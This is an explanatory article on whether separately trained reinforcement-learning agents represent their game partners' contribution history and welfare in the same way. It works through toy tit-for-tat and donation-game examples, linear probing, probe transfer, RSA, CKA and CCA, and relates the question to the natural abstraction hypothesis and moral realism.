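# Do independently trained agents converge on the same internal representations of their social partners?

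## What does it mean for two agents to represent a partner in the same way?

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Many such agents meet the same partner repeatedly, so they benefit from remembering something about it, such as how often it has helped. Researchers can look for this information inside the neural network that runs the agent. Two networks trained separately may hold it in the same arrangement, or they may play equally well by different means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the insides of networks, uses "convergent learning" to refer to the general question of whether networks with different random starting points learn similar representations. The answer matters for claims that a concept is a natural abstraction, meaning one that a wide range of learners would form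 because of how the world is structured.

Representing a partner in the same way could mean making the same moves, holding the same information, representing the same partners as similar, or using a piece of information for the same purpose. Even very simple agents can match in one of these respects and differ in another.

### Agents, runs and seeds

At each step an agent receives an observation and picks an action. Its policy is the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A single observation rarely reveals a partner's character, so the agent needs a memory. In a recurrent network, that memory is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) writes the update as $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$, where $o_t$ is the new observation,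 and the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of each action given the hidden state. The agent in the paper makes soup with a partner in a simulated kitchen. Its hidden state has 128 numbers, which must encode whatever the agent remembers about the partner's speed.

The architecture is the network's design, such as a recurrent network (a GRU or LSTM, for example) or a transformer, the design behind current language models. A training run trains a network once from its own random starting weights, and the seed is the number that fixes the run's random draws. Changing only the seed can change both the trained network and how well it performs. *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a robotics simulator, reports that five runs of a hovering task with the same seed ended in identical networks, while five runs with different seeds produced no two identical networks and final rewards that varied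 by about 7 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a larger effect from 2018, when Henderson and colleagues changed only the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap.

### Two games and two facts about a partner

Research on cooperation relies heavily on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Both do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection, but in any single round each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. The payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The game requires T > R > P > S, and also 2R > T + S, so that taking turns exploiting each other earns less than steady cooperation. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of cooperation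 through cumulative reciprocity*, use the political scientist Robert Axelrod's classic values of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

Repeated giving is a special case. In the donation game, a player who cooperates pays a cost *c* so that the other receives a larger benefit *b*. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) uses this game as its main example. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) trains its agents with payoffs that amount to a donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.

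| Agent's move | Partner's move | Agent's payoff | Axelrod's values | Donation game | Agent, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 | Partner, *b* = 2, *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | R | 3 | *b* − *c* | 1 | 1 |
| C | D | S | 0 | −*c* | −1 | 2 |
| D | C | T | 5 | *b* | 2 | −1 |
| D | D | P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A partner's contribution history is the record of how often, and when, it cooperated. A partner's last *n* moves can form $2^n$ different sequences, but an agent that only counts cooperative moves can distinguish just *n* + 1 cases. In the evolutionary simulations of Glynatsi and colleagues, longer memory raised cooperation among strategies that could respond to the sequence, but not among strategies that only counted. Even the full sequence may not reveal the partner's strategy. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a language model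 play against five fixed opponents with the latest ten rounds in view, and they note that different opponents can produce the same record. For example, an unconditional cooperator and a partner who merely returns cooperation look alike for as long as the model cooperates.

Partner welfare is the payoff the partner has received or can expect. In the donation game, the total so far equals *b* times the number of rounds in which the agent gave, minus *c* times the number in which the partner gave, so welfare depends on both players' moves. If the partner gives every round and the agent never does, the partner has a perfect contribution history, but its total payoff falls by *c* each round.

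### One behaviour, two memories

Tit-for-tat is the strategy that cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. Two agents can both play it while tracking different quantities. The last-move agent keeps a single number *x*, which is 1 if the partner has just defected and 0 otherwise, and defects when *x* is 1. The counting agent keeps two running totals, the partner's defections *p* and its own defections *q*, and defects when *p* exceeds *q*. This second rule is Li and colleagues' cumulative reciprocity with the tolerance set to zero. More tolerant versions allow the partner a larger surplus of defections before they respond.

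As long as no player makes a move by mistake, the two agents make identical moves against every partner. When the partner first defects, the surplus *p* − *q* rises to 1 and the counting agent defects in the next round. The surplus stays at 1 while both defect and returns to 0 once the partner cooperates while the agent defects. So *p* − *q* always equals *x*.

Now suppose the agent plays against a tit-for-tat partner and defects by mistake in round 5. The partner retaliates in round 6. The last-move agent responds by defecting in round 7, and the two continue to punish each other in alternate rounds. The counting agent cooperates in round 7 because each player has defected once, which leaves no surplus.

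Sameness of behaviour is therefore always relative to a set of situations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, warns that two networks may agree on a set of inputs because the inputs are easy, and that unfamiliar inputs tend to bring out differences. It also stresses that similar outputs can result from different representations. Here, one agent's representation is a single number and the other's is two, yet the agents behave the same until somebody makes a mistake.

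### The same information

Researchers commonly fit a linear probe to find out what a hidden state contains. They record hidden states $h$ in many situations, label each with the quantity of interest, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. They then test the probe on new cases, and how well it predicts the quantity is called decodability. Mon-Williams and colleagues fitted such probes to predict how fast a partner could work. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience of the partner.

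In the tit-for-tat example, a probe can decode the partner's last move from both agents. For the last-move agent, it reads *x*; for the counting agent, it computes *p* − *q* using weights 1 and −1. A probe can fully decode the partner's total number of defections only from the counting agent. A probe for that total on the last-move agent would still beat chance, because a partner who has just defected is more likely to be a habitual defector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists such correlations as a standard hazard of probing. The review recommends simple probes and a control with random labels, which shows whether a probe is fitting noise. That control would not reveal the correlation here. Detecting it would require testing the probe on partners whose last move is unrelated to their overall record.

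A linear probe would recover partner welfare perfectly from the counting agent, even though welfare plays no part in that agent's design. A tit-for-tat agent copies each of its partner's moves one round late, so if it makes no slips, it has given as often as its partner, plus once more if the partner has just defected. The partner's total payoff is then $(b - c)G + bx$, where *G* is the number of times the partner gave and *x* is 1 if the partner has just defected and 0 otherwise. At any given round, *G* and *x* both follow from *p* and *q* by simple arithmetic. An experimenter who found welfare with such a probe might easily conclude that the agent keeps track of it.

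Decodability concerns one agent at a time. If one probe works on agent A and another works on agent B, both agents contain the information, possibly in different forms. Probe transfer is a more demanding test because it uses a probe fitted on A to read B. A's probe weights cannot be applied directly to B, since the hidden states may differ in length and each network has its own axes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) run both networks on the same neutral inputs and fit a linear map between their hidden states, without labels for the concept. They then use the map to estimate A's state from B's, and apply A's probe to the estimate. Among three language models from different families, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Neither concept is a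 fact about a partner, so the result is only an analogy for social variables.

A probe for the last move transfers in both directions between the two tit-for-tat agents, but a probe for the total does not, because no map can rebuild the counts from *x*. *Social-JEPA* (2026), which moves probes between separately trained models in a similar way, gives a matching cause of failure, which is that the linear map may not preserve the features the probe needs. Transfer can also fail because the map fits the data it was trained on but not new cases.

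### The same geometry

Two agents may also be compared by which partners they place near each other. Take three partners after ten rounds without slips.

| Partner | Moves | Last-move agent: *x* | Counting agent: (*p*, *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late defector | CCCCCCCCCD | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Constant defector | DDDDDDDDDD | 1 | (10, 9) |
| Constant cooperator | CCCCCCCCCC | 0 | (0, 0) |

The last-move agent represents the late defector and the constant defector as the same point. The counting agent places the late defector at distance 1 from the constant cooperator and almost 13 from the constant defector. The two agents would make the same move as each other against each partner in the next round, but they represent different pairs of partners as similar. Measures such as representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment compare networks using tables of such distances or similarities.

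Two agents' representations can also differ in geometry when they contain exactly the same information. Suppose a third agent stores the sum *p* + *q* and the surplus *p* − *q* multiplied by 100. Every linear probe that works on the counting agent has an equally good counterpart for this agent, because new probe weights can undo the change. But the late defector is now 18 units from the constant defector and about 100 from the constant cooperator. Whether these two agents "represent partners in the same way" depends on which changes of coordinates we ignore. Klabunde and colleagues report that researchers disagree about this. Some want to ignore every invertible linear change, since the next layer of a network could reverse it. Others would ignore only rotations, which preserve distances, arguing that training is sensitive to other linear changes.

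### The same function

An agent may hold information that it never uses. The counting agent's total *p* + *q* is perfectly decodable, and its decisions depend on *p* − *q* alone. To detect such cases, experimenters intervene on the hidden state. One method, amnesic probing, removes whatever lies along the probe's direction *w*:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and checks whether behaviour changes. Removing the direction of the sum leaves every choice of the counting agent as it was. Removing the direction of the surplus makes it cooperate with everyone, including the constant defector. Activation patching works by substitution instead. The experimenter copies the component along the probe's direction from one situation into another, for example the surplus recorded with a constant defector into a game with a constant cooperator, and sees whether the agent now defects. A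 null result is hard to read, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions: the network may keep a second copy of the information elsewhere and act on that.

By this standard, *x* and *p* − *q* play the same role in the two agents, at least until someone makes a mistake. After the mistake in round 5 they no longer do, which shows that the counting agent was never guided by the last move itself.

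There is some evidence that a representation can be read in the same way in two agents without having the same effect on their output. Sadeghi and Becker also transferred steering directions, which an experimenter adds to a hidden state to push the model's output towards a concept. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did, but only three of the twelve met the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance for a clear verdict.

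### What "independently trained" excludes

Agreement between two networks is informative only if neither could have got its representation from the other or from a common ancestor. If one network controls both players, comparing their representations just compares the network with itself. Two runs with the same seed can be equally uninformative, as the identical networks in *GzDRL* illustrate.

Shared pretraining is easier to miss. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, runs with different seeds use the same data and recipe but different training randomness. The seed sets the initial weights only for the two policies trained from scratch. When runs start from the same pretrained model, most of what they have learned comes from that model, whatever their seeds. They can still behave very differently, so varied behaviour doesn't show that agents are independent. Four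 seeds of SmolVLA, which starts from a pretrained model, succeeded on 3, 9, 3 and 6 of ten trials.

Independently trained agents also must not have trained against each other. Weis and colleagues use a method called independent A2C, but its agents are not independent in this sense. Each agent adjusts only its own weights and treats the others as part of its surroundings, but it spends half its episodes playing other learning agents, and the experiment depends on learners shaping one another. For example, two agents that had each learned to extort a partner pushed each other towards cooperation. If such a pair ended up with matching representations, they might have settled on a private convention. Partners with frozen policies, like those in the kitchen experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues, avoid this problem, because two agents can train against copies of the same partners without influencing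 each other.

Two agents may share the same game, rewards and range of partners. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) define convergence precisely. They describe each model by its learning conditions: data, sample size, type of network, objective and training procedure. They then draw one model independently from each set of conditions and consider the probability that the pair passes a stated test of agreement. Agreement is reliable at level $1 - \delta$ if that probability is at least $1 - \delta$. Under this definition, convergence is a property of the training conditions, and one pair of matching agents is a single sample from those conditions.

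## Why does a natural-abstraction claim about moral concepts need agreement between models?

A probe that reads partner welfare from one agent provides evidence about that agent, but the claim that partner welfare is a natural abstraction is about learners in general, including ones that nobody has trained yet. The claim rests on a theory of why different learners should end up with the same concepts, and agreement between learners is one of its predictions.

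### Wentworth's hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the theory, and a plan for testing it, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It begins with physics. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict how the rest of the gearbox will move we need only the gear's angle of rotation. For a gas in a box, the total energy, the volume and the number of particles are enough, because collisions soon scramble everything else. Wentworth calls summaries like these abstractions, and splits the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

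- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries.

In principle, researchers could test the first two claims without training a network, by simulating a system in detail, computing which information survives at a distance, and comparing the result with human concepts. Convergence is a claim about learners, so testing it requires several of them. A commenter on the post asked whether convergence might just mean that different systems make the same predictions and recommendations. Wentworth said it did not, because the hypothesis concerns the structures inside the systems.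 He added that he was not sure exactly which class of systems the claim covers.

Wentworth relied on agreement between networks in an earlier post, *Alignment By Default*. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the information about the trees, but has no separate representation of them. Neural networks trained for prediction often have one, in a single neuron or a single direction in activation space. Wentworth infers that "tree" is a natural abstraction because this happens across a reasonable variety of architectures and datasets. If it happened in only one network, a peculiarity of that network could explain it.

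### Values and the inputs to values

The 2021 post claims that concepts of the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural. Wentworth calls these concepts the inputs to human values. Whether the values themselves are natural is a separate question. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth treats human values as a property of humans, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees, and gives roughly a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent them simply. He says much of his remaining doubt is about how to treat properties of natural abstractions.

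A commenter on the 2021 post argues that values are the harder case. A human concept is natural only if it depends much more on the thing it refers to than on the evolutionary or cultural history of the people who use it. That is more plausible for "tree" than for "justice". Game theory may supply some natural concepts close to justice, but the human concept probably also depends on our innate social instincts, which are complicated and could have evolved differently. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to AI safety, similarly argues that a specific moral outlook, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, while some parts of human values and some of their inputs plausibly are.

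Contribution history and partner welfare are inputs to an agent's decisions. An agent that exploits generous partners has as much use for a record of their generosity as an agent that repays them. So if every capable agent encoded partner welfare in the same way, welfare would be a natural concept, but we would still not know whether any of the agents aimed to promote it.

### Why one readable model is not enough

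A linear probe can sometimes read a variable from a network that has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that, under certain technical conditions, a linear probe can recover the variables behind the data from random features to any desired accuracy, given enough features. In the paper's experiment, a fixed random transformation turned two hidden numbers into 256 inputs for a small network. An untrained network with random weights, about 100 units wide, was enough for a probe to recover the two numbers almost perfectly.

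Probes also succeed on untrained copies of more realistic models. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether a language model understands readings from industrial machines. A probe could detect machine faults from the model's activations, but a probe on an untrained copy of the network did just as well, with an accuracy of 0.84, and simple statistics of the raw signal gave 0.83. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a closer parallel to a reinforcement learning agent, a policy that builds molecules step by step and is rewarded according to their drug-likeness score. Probes read every property tested about as well from an untrained network of the same design, and for drug-likeness the trained and untrained scores differed by less than 0.005. So even if an agent's reward included its partner's welfare, a good welfare probe would not show that training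 had made the agent represent welfare. An untrained recurrent network that receives both players' moves will also carry information about them.

Comparing models does not automatically solve this problem. In the mathematical setting that Kutluozen and colleagues use, the similarities between inputs approach fixed values as a random network gets wider, and those values depend on the network's design, not on the random draw. Two wide untrained networks of the same design will therefore agree with each other, so agreement between trained agents is informative only to the extent that it exceeds agreement between untrained ones.

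The result of a single training run may also be an accident. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on two pretrained models that received the same plain fine-tuning and were then tested on unfamiliar questions that required combining two facts. Averaged over four fine-tuning seeds, one model scored 0.278 and the other 0.370. An experimenter with only one of these models could not have known how typical it was.

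Repeating the analysis of one policy does not show whether independently trained policies share features. A S and colleagues used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the policy's activations into simpler features. They trained the autoencoder with five seeds and found that a small subset of the features recurred. All five versions used activations from the same policy, which was trained once and no longer exists. The recurring features are evidence that the autoencoder is partly reliable, but it is unknown whether a second policy would have had them.

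### A welfare probe with no concept of welfare

A variable can also be readable only because its ingredients are, as welfare was in the tit-for-tat agent that counted defections. Suppose that in a donation game each gift costs the giver 1 and brings the receiver 3. Let *g* be the number of gifts the agent has made and *k* the number its partner has made. The partner's welfare so far is

$$W = 3g - k.$$

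Suppose an agent's hidden state consists of the two counts, and the agent gives whenever its partner has given at least as often as it has (*k* ≥ *g*). A probe with weights 3 and −1 reads partner welfare from this hidden state without error, but the agent's decisions depend only on comparing the two counts and don't use the factor of 3.

An agent can even score well without remembering anything about its partner. If *g* and *k* vary equally and independently across games, *g* alone accounts for 90 percent of the variance in *W*, because each of the agent's own gifts counts three times as much as one of the partner's. A probe for partner welfare could therefore reach an $R^2$ of 0.9, which would look like a strong result, even if the agent only keeps count of its own gifts.

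Suppose a second agent, trained separately, stores the total *t* = *g* + *k* and the difference *d* = *g* − *k*. A linear map recovers the counts from these, so the first agent's welfare probe transfers perfectly. On the second agent, it computes *t* + 2*d*, which equals 3*g* − *k*. A probe for the agent's own payoff, 3*k* − *g*, transfers equally well, and so does a probe for 7*g* + 5*k*, which measures nothing of interest. The probes transfer because both agents encode the two counts, even though neither has a concept of welfare.

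To show convergence on welfare, an experimenter has to show that these agents represent welfare in a way that they don't represent arbitrary combinations of the same counts. One candidate measure, which Kutluozen and colleagues call reverse predictivity, runs a probe backwards. It is the share of the hidden state's variance that a linear function of the variable can predict. The table shows this share for the two agents above and for a third that stores only *W*, again assuming that the counts vary equally and independently.

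| Variable | Agents storing both counts, or their total and difference | Agent storing only *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's welfare, 3*g* − *k* | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Agent's own payoff, 3*k* − *g* | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Agent's gifts, *g* | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Partner's gifts, *k* | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Arbitrary mixture, 7*g* + 5*k* | 0.50 | 0.35 |

In the agents that store the ingredients, every combination scores the same, but in the third agent welfare scores highest. If welfare scored highest across a set of independently trained agents, that would be much better evidence of a shared concept than any number of transferred probes, though still incomplete. Kutluozen and colleagues stress that a high score does not establish the kind of representation they are looking for, and that a network that encodes a variable faithfully along a curve can score low. The score also doesn't show whether the agent acts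 on welfare.

Conditional probing, a common control for correlated features, doesn't help here. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a study of language model representations, describes this 2021 method, which adds a control variable to the probe. The two counts determine welfare exactly, so using them as controls leaves no further information about welfare to decode. The agent that stores only *W* would therefore fail this test along with the others.

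The example also challenges a claim Wentworth makes in the discussion of the 2021 post. He expects the space of natural abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that a mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but no other natural concept lies arbitrarily close to it. In his view, a mind's needs and values affect which concepts it picks from the set, but not what the set contains. Another commenter doubted this and expected concepts to shift gradually with small changes in a system's values, training or senses. Wentworth replied that different clustering methods may draw slightly different boundaries, but they produce one of a few distinct groupings.

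With gifts there are no obvious clusters. The quantities 3*g* − *k*, 2.9*g* − *k* and 2*g* − *k* lie on a continuum that runs down to *g* − *k*, the balance of favours. Only the payoff rule distinguishes 3 from the other coefficients. If welfare is a natural abstraction in this game, separately trained agents should settle on 3, even though they could have represented the balance of favours or something in between.

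### Agreement that depends on shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post offering a rival to Wentworth's view, accepts that learners often agree but disputes what that agreement implies. It compares the agreement to convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins look alike, although their ancestors did not, because both had to move fast and efficiently through water. The shared shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, look nothing like them. On this view, learners will form the same concept when their data, tasks and selection pressures are similar and only a limited range of solutions work. Their agreement can be real and robust in experiments and still break when the architecture or the training changes.

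The post's main example is image recognition. Standard classifiers identify apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the picture can make a classifier label the apple a toaster with high confidence. The post describes work by Fort in which classifiers had to give consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. The changes that fooled these classifiers were ones people could recognise too, such as a dark outline that turned a cloud into a mountain. So training with this added constraint made the networks' vision more like human vision.

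Kutluozen and colleagues measured a small case of the same dependence. They trained their network with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Probes recovered the two hidden numbers perfectly either way, but the numbers accounted for 99 percent of the variance in the network's features with the penalty and only 78 percent without it. If every laboratory used weight decay, all their networks would appear to have converged on a particularly clean representation, partly because of the penalty.

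There is a hint that facts about partners behave this way too. In the kitchen experiments of Mon-Williams and colleagues, agents that could not directly influence their partners' behaviour held much less information about the partners' abilities, even less than agents that had met only one partner in training. Their partners still differed in ability, but the agents had less to gain from knowing about those differences.

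The two hypotheses may not be rivals. A commenter on the 2026 post argues that the pressures that matter are close to universal, since every learner benefits from predicting well and from using little time and memory. If these pressures are enough to make learners agree, calling an abstraction convergent is about as strong a claim as calling it natural. The claim is weaker and less interesting if learners must also share other pressures, and the commenter guesses that they must in order to agree on "good" as humans understand it.

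Partner welfare may also be a concept that agents converge on only under certain conditions. If an agent is rewarded only for its own payoff, and its partners' giving doesn't depend on how well off they are, it can ignore their welfare and still predict everything that affects its reward and use its memory as efficiently as possible. Agreement among agents whose partners stop giving when they become poor would then show only that the concept is convergent under that condition. To argue that it is natural, researchers would have to vary the partners, the rewards and the architecture, and find that the agreement persists. The same applies to the Platonic representation hypothesis, the broader claim that capable models tend towards one shared picture of reality. According to the 2026 post, convergence under shared pressures explains most of the evidence for that hypothesis as well.

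### Could a concept be natural without agreement?

If models fail to agree on a concept, the concept may still be natural. Wentworth notes in the same discussion that people on an island near the equator may never form the concept of snow, though they would recognise it as a distinct thing if they saw it. Lack of interest can have a similar effect, since an alien who cared about nothing on the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree. Ability may also matter. Another commenter points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, which does not make zero unnatural. AISafety.info allows that an AI system might not use a natural abstraction at all, in which case the evidence that it is natural would be that the system needed little data to learn it.

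In *Dialogue*, a 2026 written debate about whether there is a natural abstraction of Good, the researcher known as Davidad makes the argument from ability for moral concepts. He maintains that leading language models grasped this abstraction somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and that most humans have not. If he is right, disagreement among weaker systems or among people is only weak evidence against the abstraction. But Davidad says that his confidence returned through talking with the models, and his opponent replies that their answers to moral questions are contradictory and depend heavily on the prompt. The opponent also thinks that the answers a person draws out tend to reflect that person's own psychology. Comparing the internal representations of separately trained models would at least remove that influence.

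A natural-abstraction claim should require agreement only among learners that have encountered the relevant facts, have a use for them and are capable enough to represent them. The last condition can make the claim untestable, because defenders can always blame a failure to agree on lack of ability. To avoid this, they need to say in advance how they will measure ability and predict that agreement rises with it. They couldn't blame lack of ability if the agent plays the donation game as well as possible, knows both players' moves and has a reason to track its partner's welfare.

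### Would agreement support moral realism?

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Agreement between independently trained minds does not support this view in the way that two astronomers' separate reports of a comet support the comet's existence. Evolutionary debunking arguments in metaethics show why. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe these arguments as holding that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that debunks them. The usual reasoning is that selection favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. If this fully explains why we hold a value, our holding it is little reason to believe that it is right. Dale and Saad contend that, on a wide range of approaches, solving the alignment problem requires dealing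 with these arguments.

Training can shape agents as natural selection shapes animals. Where partners repay generosity, an agent gets more reward by tracking who has given what. That incentive would lead many well-trained agents to do so, which explains their agreement without appealing to moral facts. A commenter on the 2026 post argues similarly that if human moral instincts are adaptations to life in large groups of mostly unrelated primates, all human cultures could share the idea of good even if an intelligent species that lived like ants lacked it. Language models have an even more direct reason to agree, since they learn from human writing.

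The argument debunks only part of what such an agent learns. A partner's payoff is an ordinary fact about the game, and agents that converge on it have found something real, for reasons that involve the payoff itself. But the training story does not support the further thought that the partner's welfare matters. A realist can reply that welfare really is good, so the pressures of cooperation lead learners towards a moral truth. This would make the agreement more than a coincidence, but the reply assumes that welfare is good, which is a moral belief with an evolutionary history of its own. Disagreement between agents would not count for much against realism either, since there could be moral facts that no amount of training on payoffs would lead an agent to detect.

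## How is the similarity of two agents' representations measured?

The most direct way to compare two networks is to look for matching units. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) did this in *Convergent Learning* with four image-recognition networks that had the same design but different random seeds. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in another whose activity correlated with it most strongly across a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs were nearly identical, but the worst had correlations of only about 0.3. Groups of units in different networks often covered the same low-dimensional space along different axes. Unit-by-unit matching misses this agreement, so most later measures give the same score whichever way the axes point.

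Similarity measures differ in which changes to a representation leave the score the same. A rotation (which here includes reflections and reorderings of the units) preserves every distance between hidden states. Rescaling multiplies every distance by the same factor. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, which can change which hidden states are close to each other. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a measure cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by a change that leaves its score the same.

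### Four partners and four agents

Suppose four partners have defected 0, 1, 2 and 3 times, and four agents remember them as follows.

| Partner's defections | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | (3, 4) | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | (6, 8) | 0 | (1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | 3 | (9, 12) | 1 | (1, 1, 1) |

Agent A stores the number of times its partner has defected. Agent B stores the same number, multiplied by five and rotated into two dimensions. Agent C has a signal that turns on only at the third defection, and agent D switches on one more unit for each defection.

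A linear probe detects "defected three times" perfectly in all four agents. On A it tests whether the count exceeds 2.5, and on C whether the mark exceeds 0.5. An experimenter who used only this probe would find no difference between the agents. A probe for the full count is also perfect on A, B and D, but on C it explains only 60 percent of the variance.

For most of the measures below, the experimenter gives both agents the same *n* inputs and records their hidden states in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input and one column per unit. The tables can have different numbers of columns. If the agents play games, the experimenter replays identical histories to both, because agents that chose their own moves would soon be in different games. The experimenter then usually centres each column by subtracting its mean, which removes any constant shift between the agents.

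### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain regions, species and computational models. For each network, they make a table of the dissimilarities between every pair of inputs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic version, a symmetric table with zeros on the diagonal, so only the entries on one side of the diagonal carry information. The researchers list those entries for each network and correlate the two lists:

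$$\text{RSA}(X, Y) = \text{corr}\big(d_X(i,j),\; d_Y(i,j)\big) \quad \text{over all pairs } i < j.$$

*Representational geometry*, a review of the approach, explains that comparing tables, unlike comparing activity directly, doesn't require knowing which unit in one system corresponds to which in the other. That correspondence is difficult to establish.

In the example there are six pairs of partners: 0–1, 0–2, 0–3, 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. Agent A's distances for these pairs are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1. Agent B's are 5, 10, 15, 5, 10 and 5, which are five times A's, so the correlation between A and B is 1. Agent C's are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their correlation with A's is about 0.45. A and C both put partner 3 far from partner 0, but C does not separate partners 0, 1 and 2.

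The choice of distance determines which changes to a representation leave the score the same. With ordinary (Euclidean) distances, as here, rotating, rescaling or shifting either representation doesn't change the score. The original version of RSA instead correlates the two activity patterns across units, and Klabunde and colleagues note that a rotation can then change the result. Researchers also choose how to compare the two lists of distances. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, gives 0.42 for A and C.

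A single correlation for the whole table may barely reflect the variable of interest. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, used a more targeted measure on agents that navigate a maze. They computed the similarity of the hidden states for every pair of positions, then compared the average over pairs that call for the same action with the average over all pairs. With social agents, an experimenter could average over pairs of partners that have given equally often, or that are equally well off.

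### Linear centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables, but it uses similarities. The linear version, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks, is

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where *X* and *Y* are centred and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The formula seems to compare units, since $Y^\top X$ pairs every unit of one network with every unit of the other. But $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2$ equals the sum of the products of matching entries in $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, which hold the dot products between inputs. So CKA is the cosine of the angle between two tables of similarities. It runs from 0 to 1.

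For agents A and C the calculation is short. After centring, A's values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares add up to 5. C's are −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.75, and their squares add up to 0.75. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding gives 1.5. The score is therefore

$$\frac{1.5^2}{5 \times 0.75} = 0.6.$$

When each agent stores a single number, as here, CKA is the squared correlation between the two numbers. CKA is 1 for A and B because rotation and rescaling don't affect it.

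Stretching one direction of the hidden states more than another does affect CKA. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA gives more weight to the directions along which hidden states vary most. They consider this an advantage, since networks trained from different seeds tend to share their high-variance directions. It can be a drawback when studying a social variable, because an agent's hidden state might mostly encode its surroundings and very little about its partner.

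### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{w_X,\, w_Y} \text{corr}(X w_X,\; Y w_Y).$$

Canonical correlation analysis takes a weighted sum of each network's unit activations, choosing the weights so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the narrower network has no independent directions left. The squared correlations are often averaged into a single score. Because the procedure can choose any weights, applying an invertible linear map to either network's activations does not change the score.

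Canonical correlation analysis and CKA give different results for two of the earlier tit-for-tat agents. One stored the defection counts *p* and *q*, and the other stored an invertible linear transformation of them, so every canonical correlation between their representations is 1. Their CKA on the three partners in that example is only 0.33.

Invariance to every invertible linear map has a serious drawback. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property gives the same score to all representations that have at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Centring reduces the number of units required for four partners to three. Agent D has three, so its canonical correlation is 1 with A, with C, and even with an agent that gave each partner a random number. Mon-Williams and colleagues' kitchen agents have hidden states of 128 numbers, so a high score between two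 of them would be evidence of similarity only if they were compared on well over 129 different situations.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the measures on ten image-recognition networks that had the same ten-layer design but different random seeds. They checked how often the layer most similar to a given layer of one network was the corresponding layer in another. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3 percent of the time, while the two versions of CCA did so only 1.4 and 10.6 percent of the time. This is good evidence that CKA detects a real correspondence between layers that CCA misses. But the result depends on the networks, since all the measures did reasonably well on a set of transformers.

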